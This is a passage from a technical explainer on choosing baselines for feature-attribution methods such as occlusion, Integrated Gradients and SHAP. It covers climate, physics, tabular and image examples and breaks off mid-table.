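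With the 1850–1880 baseline, the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific stand out, while many regions in the deep tropics lose their importance. Most of the same regions stand out with the 2070–2100 baseline, but with negative scores, because 2022 was cooler than that period. The Himalayas are among the most important regions with both of these baselines but matter much less with the zero baseline.

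The linear formula suggests why. In a nearly linear network, a pixel's score is roughly its weight times its difference from the baseline. A tropical pixel is more than 20 degrees above zero but has warmed far less than that since the nineteenth century. A pixel high in the mountains averages much closer to zero, so a zero baseline gives it a low score even if the network relies on it heavily to detect warming.

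Some regions differed a lot from the baseline but still scored close to zero, which suggests that the network gives them little weight. The high latitudes warmed strongly after 1850–1880 but contributed almost nothing. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming. The eastern tropical Pacific didn't stand out either, even though the 2025 map contains a strong El Niño-type pattern there, which suggests that the network has learned to ignore this kind of natural fluctuation.

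### How far the lesson carries over to occlusion

The climate study didn't use occlusion, but its main lesson should apply to occlusion too. For each baseline, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps, probably because the network is simple and the task nearly linear. Occlusion agrees with both methods on a nearly additive model, so occluding one pixel at a time with the same four baselines should produce similar maps.

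There is some evidence of such agreement on a related task. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Ham and colleagues masked patches of precipitation maps to explain a network's predictions of global temperature. The regions they identified were consistent with those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

If the network had strong interactions, an occlusion score with the 1850–1880 baseline would measure only what warming in one patch adds when the rest of the world has already warmed, because each altered map would have nineteenth-century temperatures in that patch and 2022 temperatures everywhere else. The baseline also affects how strange the altered map looks. A patch from 1850–1880 differs from its surroundings by a degree or so in most places, whereas a patch of zeros puts freezing air over a tropical ocean.

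Mamalakis and colleagues also warn against comparing attribution methods that use different baselines. Suppose someone runs occlusion with its usual zero baseline and Integrated Gradients with the 1850–1880 average. The two maps would differ greatly even on a linear network, and a reader could easily mistake this for a disagreement between the methods.

### Comparing explanations with known physics

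A well-chosen baseline makes the comparison clear, but the scores still describe the model, which may have learned the wrong relationships. Checking this is difficult because researchers rarely know the true relationships. Higgs and colleagues got around the problem by training a network on Lorenz-63, a simplified model of fluid convection from 1963 that has three variables and known equations:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
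- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic. Plotted in three dimensions, its path traces a butterfly shape, circling within one lobe for a while and then crossing to the other. The network receives the current values of x, y and z and predicts their values 0.25 time units later. Its predictions account for 99.99 percent of the variation in the test data.

To derive reference attributions, Higgs and colleagues first used the equations to calculate how a small change in each current variable affects each future one. They then put these derivatives into the formula of an attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients, in place of the network's gradients. The resulting attribution for that comparison comes from the physics and doesn't depend on the network.

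One reference is for methods with an explicit baseline, namely Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, and uses the system's average state as the baseline. Another is for methods with a built-in baseline, such as Gradient × Input, which compares with zero. A third is for plain gradients and needs no baseline.

At 500 sampled states, the attribution methods agreed well with the reference built for their own type. They gave the correct sign in 90 to 100 percent of cases, excluding the smallest effects, and the sizes of their scores correlated with the reference at 0.86 to 0.99, except for one variant that did worse. When Higgs and colleagues compared the same methods with the reference for the other type, the signs still agreed in 65 to 76 percent of cases, but the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. A method can therefore look badly wrong because the reference is for a different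 comparison. The difference in baseline may not explain the whole drop, since the two types also combine the gradients differently.

The Lorenz system also shows why a neutral baseline is hard to find. The state (0, 0, 0) is mathematically natural, but it is an unstable point that the system never visits in normal operation. The average state may not occur either, especially in systems with many variables. For real weather forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest baselines such as the average for that day of the year or another forecast, depending on the aim of the explanation.

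They found, surprisingly, that the explanations can be furthest from the physics where the forecasts are best. Within a lobe, small errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong relationships between the variables. In the region between the lobes, a tiny change can determine which lobe the system enters. Forecasts are worse there, but the explanations match the physics better.

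Higgs and colleagues calculated how unevenly the system stretches small changes in different directions at each state. As the stretching became more uneven, the mismatch with the appropriate reference fell for six of the seven methods, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.80, while the forecast error tended to rise, with a weak correlation of 0.23. These results come from a single system with three variables, and nobody has tested whether operational weather models behave the same way. They are still good evidence that accurate predictions don't guarantee physically correct explanations. Occlusion was not among the seven methods, but it would face the same problem because it also measures what the network has learned.

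### When zero means solid rock

In the climate example, a zero baseline gave a correct but unhelpful explanation. In other physical problems, zero can change how the system works. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) estimates Shapley values for neural operators, networks that take a whole physical field as input and predict another. In its heat-flow problem, setting a region to zero just means that the region starts with no heat. In Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material such as rock, the input is the permeability of each cell. A cell with zero permeability blocks all flow, so using zero to represent an absent feature adds an obstacle.

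Stiller and colleagues compared the zero baseline with one that sets each cell to the average permeability of the sample. In their example, the zero baseline concentrated the importance in the cells around the point being predicted, which control the flow into it. With the average baseline, cells throughout the field contributed. On a grid of 1,024 cells, the median correlation between the two maps was weak, at −0.24. In a second problem, where a substance spreads through a material and sticks to it, the correlation was −0.02.

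A standard quality check did not reveal this. Stiller and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the network's output when random groups of cells are set to the baseline, where 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.950 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the average. Each test used the same baseline as the map it was testing, so a good result shows that the map accurately describes the comparison with that baseline, but not which comparison is useful.

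They recommend an average baseline for quantities such as permeability and density, where zero isn't an admissible value. A zero baseline would still suit an engineer who wants to know what happens if part of the rock is sealed. Occlusion seems better than the Shapley value for that purpose, because it seals one cell and leaves the fluid free to flow around it, while the Shapley value also averages over cases in which much of the surrounding rock is already sealed.

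### Does a classifier need more than one baseline?

The models in these physical examples predict quantities, and Mamalakis and colleagues think that matching the baseline to the question takes less care in classification. When a model predicts a temperature, the baseline has to set what the prediction is compared with, but a classifier already has a fixed list of alternatives. They conclude that a single neutral baseline should be enough for a classifier. Following the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, they suggest an input that favours no category over any other.

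In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) argue for using a different baseline for each rival category. Suppose a classifier distinguishes apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness is a good reason to call a fruit an apple rather than a banana, but it doesn't help explain why the fruit is an apple rather than an orange, so that explanation should focus on colour.

A small linear model shows what is at stake. Let r be 1 for a red fruit and 0 for an orange one, and let s be 1 for a round fruit and 0 otherwise. The model's raw scores are:

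- apple = 2r + 3s
- orange = 2(1 − r) + 3s

For a round red fruit, occluding each feature with a baseline of zero gives roundness 3 and colour 2 for the apple score. If the baseline is instead a typical orange, which is round (s = 1) but not red (r = 0), roundness scores 0 and colour still scores 2, because only colour distinguishes the two fruits. Keeping the zero baseline but measuring the effect on the difference between the apple and orange scores also gives roundness 0, because the shared evidence cancels, while colour scores 4.

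Earlier researchers had proposed this subtraction. Shih and colleagues argue that it often fails with real classifiers, because the probability of "orange" is likely to stay near zero as a blank image is turned into a picture of an apple, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. Occlusion has the same problem if covering part of an apple never makes "orange" likely. The objection is weaker for raw scores, where shared evidence can cancel as it does in the linear model.

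Their solution is to use the closest realistic image that the classifier would assign to the rival category. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the ideal baseline keeps the C-shaped stroke on the left, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. Shih and colleagues produce such images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images while another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They train the generator to satisfy three conditions:

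1. The image looks realistic.
2. The classifier assigns it to the rival category.
3. It stays close to the original.

The second condition uses the classifier under study, so the baseline reflects what that classifier labels as a 6. In another version, the researchers instead trained a separate classifier alongside the generator. The resulting baselines looked similar, but they barely changed when the researchers randomized the original classifier's weights, so explanations based on them were not specific to the model they were supposed to explain.

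Shih and colleagues tried the new baselines with occlusion, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. On the digits, the new baselines made all four methods focus more on the strokes that distinguish the two numbers. With a zero baseline, the maps hardly changed when the rival category changed, so they couldn't show why the digit was a 0 rather than a 6.

A numerical test used photographs of scenes with objects pasted onto them and treated every combination of object and scene as a category. If two categories share a scene, the explanation should focus on the object, and if they share an object, it should focus on the scene. The test measured the average attribution in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, ignoring signs, so a lower ratio is better. The ratio for Integrated Gradients was 1.591 with a zero baseline, 0.852 with the nearest training image from the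 rival category and 0.747 with a generated image. When only the scene differed, the ratio was 1.027 even with the generated baseline, so the shared object still received slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene.

Part of the improvement comes from the method itself, because every pixel the generator leaves unchanged equals its baseline and so scores zero. A generator that copied the shared area perfectly would therefore do very well on this test with almost any classifier. The test used only Integrated Gradients, but the same applies to occlusion.

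Mamalakis and colleagues are right that the list of categories supplies the possible foils, but the list doesn't show which foil the person has in mind. A neutral baseline is a reasonable choice for explaining why a picture is classified as an apple at all. A rival baseline is most useful for investigating why a classifier confuses two particular categories, where a neutral one is less helpful. For example, when a classifier mistook a ship for an airplane, the maps from Shih and colleagues highlighted the ship's pointed front and the missing sea horizon.

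These baselines are harder to obtain than a grey square because they require training an image generator for each classifier. Shih and colleagues say that the generator's quality depends on the number of categories, the number of images in each and the complexity of the task. The generator can also change irrelevant features. In a test with coloured digits, where colour was unrelated to the category, it sometimes changed a digit's colour as well as its shape unless they added a penalty for differences from the original.

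## Averaging over a background dataset

Most of the baselines so far have been single values or single inputs. When no single value is clearly the right comparison for a loan applicant's income, an analyst can compare it with many people's incomes.

To do this, the analyst takes a background dataset, such as 100 rows of the training data, and puts each row's value in place of the feature in turn. The score uses the average of the resulting outputs:

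score of feature i = f(x) − average over background rows z of f(x with xᵢ replaced by zᵢ)

The averaged score for a feature equals the mean of the occlusion scores found by using each row as the baseline in turn. Each feature needs one model run per row, so ten features and 100 rows take 1,000 runs, plus one on the original input.

### Averaging the outputs is not the same as using the average value

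Averaging the background values first and using their mean as a fixed baseline takes much less computation than averaging the outputs, but it often gives a different score. Let f(x) = x², with input x = 1 and background values −1 and 1. The output at the input is 1. The mean of the background is 0, where the output is 0, so the mean baseline gives a score of 1 − 0 = 1. The output is 1 at both background values, so averaging the outputs gives a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

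For f = x², the two scores always differ by the variance of the background values, which is 1 here. The difference can also change a score's sign. In the earlier crop model, f = −(x − 20)², the output at 25 degrees is −25. If the background temperatures are 10 and 30, their mean is the ideal 20, and the mean baseline gives a score of −25. But the output is −100 at both 10 and 30 degrees, so averaging the outputs gives a score of +75.

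The two methods agree if the output is linear in the feature, because both then give wᵢ(xᵢ − mean). For a categorical feature, the mean may not be a possible value. If a column codes owners as 1, renters as 2 and people living with family as 3, a mean of 1.7 matches no category, and a mean of 2 would code everyone as a renter. Averaging over background rows uses only values that occur in the data.

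Averaging can hide large effects, because positive and negative scores cancel. If half the rows give a score of +1 and the other half −1, the average is 0, the same as for a feature that the model ignores. The spread of the individual scores distinguishes the two cases.

### Four ways to draw the replacement

Let S be the features that keep their actual values and R the ones to remove, and let E stand for an average over random draws. Covert and colleagues set out four versions, which have the same form and differ only in where the replacement Z comes from:

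- **Uniform:** E[f(x_S, Z_R)], where each removed feature takes any value between its minimum and maximum with equal probability.
- **Product of marginals:** E[f(x_S, Z_R)], where each removed feature comes from its own column, independently of the others, so Z_R ~ the product of the p(x_j).
- **Marginal:** E[f(x_S, Z_R)], where all the removed features come from the same randomly chosen row, so Z_R ~ p(x_R).
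- **Conditional:** E[f(x_S, Z_R)], where the removed features take values that are likely given the remaining ones, so Z_R ~ p(x_R | x_S).

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method uses uniform replacement. Kernel SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values for any model, uses marginal replacement. The prediction difference analysis of Zintgraf and colleagues approximates conditional replacement.

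When the output is linear in the feature, only the average replacement value affects the score. Take the model that predicts ten more bicycle rentals per degree, and a July day at 25 °C. Suppose temperatures range from −10 to 40 °C over the year and average 12 °C, while days with the same month and other readings average 22 °C:

| Replacement | Average replacement value | Score of temperature |
|---|---|---|
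| Uniform | 15 °C | 100 |
| Marginal, or product of marginals | 12 °C | 130 |
| Conditional | 22 °C | 30 |

The score of 130 is relative to the whole year, and the score of 30 is relative to otherwise similar days. Uniform replacement gives a score relative to a climate in which 40 °C is as common as 12 °C.

Marginal replacement and the product of marginals are identical when only one feature is removed, but they can differ when a group is removed. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, taking the values −1 and 1 equally often, and let f = x₁x₂. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Marginal replacement takes both values from the same row, so the output stays at 1 and the pair scores 0. The product of marginals draws the two values separately, so they disagree half the time, the average output is 0, and the pair scores 1.

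### The duplicated feature

Marginal and conditional replacement are equivalent when the features are independent, but real features rarely are. The difference is clearest when one feature duplicates another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the model f = x₁, which ignores its second input, x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 equally often. At (1, 1) the output is 1, while the average output is ½.

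With marginal replacement, occluding x₁ lowers the average output to ½, so x₁ scores ½. Occluding x₂ changes nothing, so it scores 0. With conditional replacement, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so replacing x₁ leaves it unchanged. Both features then score 0.

Conditional Shapley values give a third answer. When neither feature is known, the expected output is ½. Learning either one raises it to 1, because each reveals the other, and learning the remaining one adds nothing. Each feature therefore contributes ½ if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of ¼, which is half of the total credit:

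| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal occlusion | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | ¼ | ¼ |

Conditional occlusion gives the same result as retraining did for the duplicated temperature column, because both measure what a feature adds once all the others are known.

### The case for marginal replacement

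Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They defined it with conditional replacement but computed it with marginal replacement, as an approximation that assumes independent features. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that trying to improve it is a mistake, because the marginal version is already the right one.

Their argument treats the model's inputs as causes of its output. Temperature and month are linked in the world, but anyone running the model can change the temperature field and leave the month field alone. Marginal replacement computes the effect of such an intervention. Conditional replacement also uses the known features as evidence about the missing ones, so a feature can get credit for what it reveals about another, which is how x₂ gets ¼ from a model that doesn't use it.

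This is a strong objection to conditional Shapley values, but it doesn't apply to conditional occlusion. If a model ignores a feature, replacing that feature alone can't change the output, wherever the replacement comes from. Conditional occlusion has the opposite problem. It gave a score of 0 to x₁, the only feature the model uses.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, using simulated data with three or ten correlated features and smartphone motion data with 561 features. From the smartphone data, they repeatedly picked four features at random and trained a model to predict one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, marginal Shapley values were closer than conditional ones to the correct attribution, which they defined as wᵢ(xᵢ − mean).

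### The case for conditional replacement

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead ask what output to expect when only some of the features are known. Someone who knows it is July would not expect a temperature of −10 °C, so an average that includes such days is a poor estimate of that output.

They simulated three features whose correlation ranged from 0 to 0.98, fitted a linear model and explained 1,000 predictions. Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every version that took the dependence into account did better once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

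Neither set of experiments can settle the dispute, because each side measured error against its own definition. Aas and colleagues measured how far attributions were from the exact conditional Shapley values, while Janzing and colleagues measured how far they were from the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Both confirmed the undisputed point that the two definitions differ when features are correlated.

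A small example makes the difference in meaning clearer. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The expected value of one feature is then 0.9 times the other:

| Input | Marginal occlusion score of x₁ | Conditional occlusion score of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 |

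The marginal score depends only on how far x₁ is from its average, whereas the conditional score depends on how unusual x₁ is given x₂. The conditional score is therefore small for an ordinary combination of the two values and large for an odd one.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows why surprise can matter. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy, and Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest Shapley values. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two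 thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. With conditional replacement, the error rate was much lower at every noise level.

Marginal replacement did badly because mixing values from different rows creates new outliers. This is a fair test of whether a method can find a broken correlation, but outlier detection is an unusually hard case for marginal replacement because the model is designed specifically to detect odd combinations. Occlusion might also do better here than the Shapley value, because it mixes in only one value at a time. Suppose a detector counted how many features disagree with the majority. Replacing one of the five odd features would lower the count half the time, and replacing any other would raise it half the time. The five would score +½ and the rest −½, which is the correct order.

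### One fact, two readings

In another experiment, on hidden discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 percent of the data, presumably by inferring much the same information from other features. Sex now had a marginal Shapley value of zero, averaged over the dataset, while the conditional Shapley values were similar for both networks.

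This case is mathematically the same as that of the duplicated feature. The model doesn't use a feature directly but does use others that reveal it, and the conditional Shapley value gives the feature credit anyway. Janzing and colleagues consider the feature irrelevant and its score false, while Frye and colleagues see a bias that marginal replacement fails to reveal. The first reading is right if the question is what the code does with the field called "sex", and the second is right if the question is whether the model's decisions correlate with sex.

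For the latter question, a conditional Shapley value is still only a warning sign, because it would also give sex some credit in a model that used job and working hours for legitimate reasons, if these features differed between men and women. Conditional occlusion wouldn't give even a warning if the other features revealed a person's sex exactly, since it would score sex at zero in both the original network and the altered one.

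Conditional replacement has a consistent interpretation in terms of information, and Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only way of removing features that agrees with the standard rules of probability. Frye and colleagues compared it with retraining, using a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions, and the Shapley values based on those forests' accuracy agreed with the conditional ones from the single original forest. This agreement is good evidence that conditional Shapley values show which features predict the outcome, but it doesn't show which features the original forest relied on, because a retrained forest can use substitutes for the missing ones.

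### Predictions where there are no data

Frye and colleagues call marginal replacement a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem, because it runs the model on combinations of feature values that don't occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy as features. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, and the training data doesn't determine what it should output for them.

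They examined how this inflates the importance of correlated features. In one simulation, the target was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁ but had no effect on the target. They trained random forests on 200 points at a time. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, as they should, but depended on both features where x₁ was high and x₂ was low, a region with almost no data.

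This happens because a decision tree predicts the average of the training points that fall in the same box as the input. A box that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some data. In some trees it includes points where both features are high, and in others points where both are low. Changing x₂ therefore changes the prediction, which makes x₂ look important. Neural networks had a different problem, because networks trained on similar data disagreed widely in the empty regions. Linear models had neither problem and ranked the features correctly even at a correlation of 0.9.

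Janzing and colleagues could reply that these forests do respond to x₂ in the empty corner, so marginal replacement describes them correctly. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that marginal scores show what the model uses. The scores combine, in a single average, the model's behaviour on real inputs and its behaviour on inputs it may never receive.

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional replacement or retraining instead, but both reduce the scores of correlated features. In a linear model, both shrink a feature's global importance by the same factor. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, that factor is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the importance falls by about four fifths even though the coefficient hasn't changed.

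Conditional replacement is also hard to do well. Aas and colleagues tried assuming a normal distribution, which works if the data are close to normal. Their alternative averages the outputs over all training rows, giving less weight to rows that are farther from the input on the known features. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights shrink with distance. If it is very large, all rows count equally and the result is marginal replacement. The weighting worked best with about three known features or fewer. Occlusion keeps all the features but one, so in a table with 20 columns the weighting would need rows that match the input on 19.

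Removing correlated features together avoids much of the dispute. In the duplicated-feature example, occluding x₁ and x₂ as a pair gives ½ under both kinds of replacement, because no other features are left to condition on. More generally, the two give the same result whenever a group is independent of all features outside it, provided that marginal replacement takes the whole group's values from the same row. Aas and colleagues likewise propose reporting one combined Shapley value for each cluster of dependent features. However, a group's score doesn't show which of its features the model uses.

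For occlusion of a single feature, marginal replacement seems the better default. It is easy to compute, and it can't give a score of zero to the only feature a model uses just because another column contains the same information. Conditional replacement is better for measuring what a value adds to the information in the other features, as with outliers.

### Baselines on five tabular datasets

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of baseline matters on real tabular data. They used five datasets, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending, with 1,993 to 50,000 rows and 11 to 561 features. They applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP to a small neural network, and Kernel SHAP to another kind of classifier. They graded each combination of method and baseline by replacing the highest-scoring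 features with random noise and measuring how far the model's F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, fell. A sharp fall suggests that the attribution found features that matter.

| Baseline | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same fixed value for every input | Good |
| Expectation | An average over a sample of training rows | Good |
| Gaussian | Random noise around the original value | Good |
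| Blurred | A mixture of each value and its neighbours | Good, and almost identical to constant |
| Uniform | A random value from the feature's range | Often little better than random |
| Maximum distance | A point as far as possible from the input | Often little better than random |

No baseline was best everywhere, and on the fraud data they all did equally well. Haug and colleagues suggest that a baseline works better the closer it is to the distribution of the data, and that uniform and maximum-distance baselines produce values too far from that distribution. This explanation fits the expectation baseline well, but it fits the Gaussian baseline less well because the noise is centred on the input being explained, not on the average of the data.

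The good result for constant baselines may not carry over to raw data. Haug and colleagues rescaled every continuous feature to a mean of zero, so a constant of zero would have been the average value. On an unscaled income column, zero would be an extreme value. The blurred baseline is odd for a table because the column order is arbitrary. Haug and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 random orders, which probably explains why it behaved like a constant.

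Haug and colleagues advise caution about tests of this kind because the tests ignore interactions between features. They also didn't include occlusion. Still, the poor results for uniform replacement are a reason to draw values from the data.

### Resampling the background

Most analysts use a sample of the training data as the background, because using all of it takes too long. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the explanation of a single prediction depends on which rows happen to be in the sample. They kept the model and the input fixed, drew 100 background rows at random and calculated Kernel SHAP values. They did this five times for every test case, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. With the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables, the highest-ranked feature changed this often:

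| Dataset | Test cases | Cases where the five runs disagreed | Pairs of runs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, the set of the top three features also differed in 49 percent of the pairs, although the scores themselves moved very little. The ranks probably changed because many features had small and nearly equal scores, so a slight shift was enough to reorder them. A measure of the overall distance between two explanations would have made them look stable.

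Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49 to 19 percent. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced it to about zero. On German Credit, it stayed at 9 to 13 percent for the neural networks under three of the four sampling methods, even with the full training set as the background. The background could no longer vary, so the remaining disagreement must have had another source. Kernel SHAP also samples which groups of features to remove. It could cover every group on the other datasets, but German Credit's 16 features form 65,536 groups, and it tried at most 1,024 of them.

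This matters for the most striking case in the study, a German Credit applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. The feature "number of existing credits" ranked from second to eleventh across the five runs, and no feature was in the top three in more than three of them. Both kinds of sampling probably contributed to this variation. The case was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

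Summarising the training data by 100 cluster centres made the explanations much more stable, but not more accurate. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those found with the full training set in 89 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for random rows. A cluster centre replaces many rows with something close to their average, so this partly brings back the problem with f = x², where the output at the average differs from the average output.

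Conditional Shapley values also varied. On Diabetes, again with the FT-Transformer, the top feature differed between repeated runs in 10.1 percent of cases with conditional replacement and 13.9 percent with marginal replacement.

Occlusion with marginal replacement doesn't sample groups of features, so the only randomness in its scores comes from the choice of rows. If the scores from single rows have a standard deviation of s, the average over K random rows has a standard error of about s/√K. With s = 0.2, that is 0.02 for 100 rows and 0.005 for 1,600. Two features whose scores differ by 0.01 could easily swap places in the ranking with 100 rows, but probably not with 1,600. Occluding ten features with 1,600 rows takes about 16,000 model runs, far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Kernel SHAP needs to combine 1,024 groups with 100 rows. For a small dataset, the simplest solution is to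 use every row.

### Choosing a subgroup

Using more background rows makes a score more precise, but it doesn't determine which group of people the rows should represent. Aas and colleagues illustrate how this group can differ with a prediction of how likely a person is to crash their car. Shapley values explain how the prediction differs from the average for everyone with a driving licence, while LIME explains how it differs from the average for people similar to that person.

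Narrowing the background changes occlusion scores too, as it changed the loan applicant's Shapley values earlier. Suppose a model adds 2 risk points for every thousand kilometres driven per year and subtracts 0.4 for every year of age. A 20-year-old drives 15,000 kilometres a year:

| Background | Average age | Average distance | Score of age | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 45 | 12,000 km | +10 | +6 |
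| Drivers under 25 | 21 | 8,000 km | +0.4 | +14 |

Compared with all drivers, this person is a risk mainly because of their age, but compared with other young drivers, the reason is how much they drive.

A narrower subgroup also moves marginal replacement towards conditional replacement. A background of people who match the person on every feature except the occluded one gives the conditional score, as far as such people exist. Most useful subgroups are in between, matching only on one or two features that matter for the question.

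If the background is limited to a subgroup, the feature that defines the subgroup can't receive much credit, because everyone in the background shares it. For example, if the background contains only women, sex gets a marginal occlusion score of zero for every woman, even in a model that relies on it heavily. That score is correct for someone asking why one woman's prediction differs from other women's, but it would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats women differently from men.

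## Covering part of an image with colour, noise, blur or generated content

An analyst who removes a value from a table can borrow one from another row. With photographs, borrowing means pasting in a patch from a different picture, which brings content of its own, such as part of another dog. Most people who occlude images use one of four other fillers:

| Filler | What it removes | What it adds | What tends to score high |
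|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | Colour and texture | A uniform shape with sharp edges | Areas far from the filler's colour |
| Random noise | Almost everything inside the patch | Speckle | Very dark and very bright areas |
| Blurred copy | Fine detail | Soft smears | Edges and fine texture |
| Content generated from the surroundings | Whatever the surroundings don't reveal | Whatever the generator invents | Content that is hard to predict from its surroundings |

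### The colour called zero

Many programs fill the patch with zeros, and the resulting colour depends on when they do it. In a raw image, zero is black. But before an image enters the network, the program usually subtracts the training average, as Zeiler and Fergus did, and divides by the standard deviation. A zero inserted after this step is the average colour. For ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 categories used in most studies of occlusion, that colour is a grey with values of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019). In networks that rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey, as in the digit example earlier.

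Whether the zero is inserted before or after normalisation can change the sign of a score. Suppose a linear model gives the normalised red value of one pixel a weight of 1. The pixel is dark, with a raw red value of 0.1, and the red channel has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. The pixel's normalised value is (0.1 − 0.485)/0.229 = −1.68, so replacing it with zero after normalisation gives a score of −1.68. A zero inserted before normalisation becomes −2.12, and the score is −1.68 + 2.12 = +0.44. Two analysts could both report a "zero baseline" for the same network and disagree about whether the pixel counts for or against the category.

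### Flat colours

A patch of pure black fur scores zero when the filler is black, however much the model relies on it, as does any feature that equals its baseline. The score of a mostly black patch depends only on its lighter pixels.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same effect with Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, the map leaves out pixels of that colour instead.

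A flat patch can also fail to hide an object, because the object's outline remains. On images, LIME removes irregular regions called superpixels and fills them with a colour. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight ways of choosing that colour, including black and the average colour of the region, the neighbouring regions or the whole image. On a photograph of a band-aid, LIME didn't rank the band-aid first with any of the eight. Lindl and colleagues say that LIME struggles when the filler is close to the original colour or when the shape of the region gives away its content. They chose this photograph because standard LIME fails on it, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

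Flat patches also affect the output when they don't cover the object. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a grey patch of 53 by 53 pixels across 1,000 photographs. When the patch lay entirely outside the box around the object, it changed the category's probability by 0.09 on average. Some of that change may be legitimate, since backgrounds carry evidence too, but generated content changed the probability by only 0.04. The effect is stronger in LIME, which greys out many regions at once. In an example of missingness bias, the classifier assigned about a fifth of LIME's altered images to just three categories: jigsaw puzzles, mazes and a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood.

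### Noise

Noise gives every pixel in the patch its own random colour. A pixel scores low if its random colour happens to be close to its real one, so a single draw produces a speckled map. Averaging over many draws removes most of the speckle but requires more model runs.

Some methods add noise to the original pixels instead of replacing them, which works poorly for occlusion. If the noise has zero mean, the altered pixels average to the original ones, so in a linear model every pixel's score tends to zero as the number of noise samples grows, even if the pixel has a large weight. In other models, the score mostly reflects the function's curvature around the input.

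### Blur

A blurred copy replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so it barely changes areas that were smooth. For example, suppose a model adds up the values of six pixels in a row, three dark and three bright (20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80). The blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours, and the row continues at the same brightness beyond both ends. The table shows each pixel's score when it is occluded alone.

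| Filler | Replacement values | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80 |
| Average colour | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | −30, −30, −30, 30, 30, 30 |
| Blur | 20, 20, 40, 60, 80, 80 | 0, 0, −20, 20, 0, 0 |

The model uses all six pixels equally, but only the two at the boundary get a score when the pixels are covered with blur. Someone looking at that map could easily conclude that the model detects edges.

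How much a blur hides depends on its radius compared with the size of the object. A blur that hides a distant bird may leave a bird in close-up as a recognisable coloured shape. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, a common setting, and the average probability of the correct category was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

### Filling in a thousand birds

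To compare fillers, Agarwal and Nguyen used a segmentation network to outline the birds in 1,000 photographs. They filled the outlines in four ways and ran an image classifier on the results:

| Filling inside the outline | Still classified correctly |
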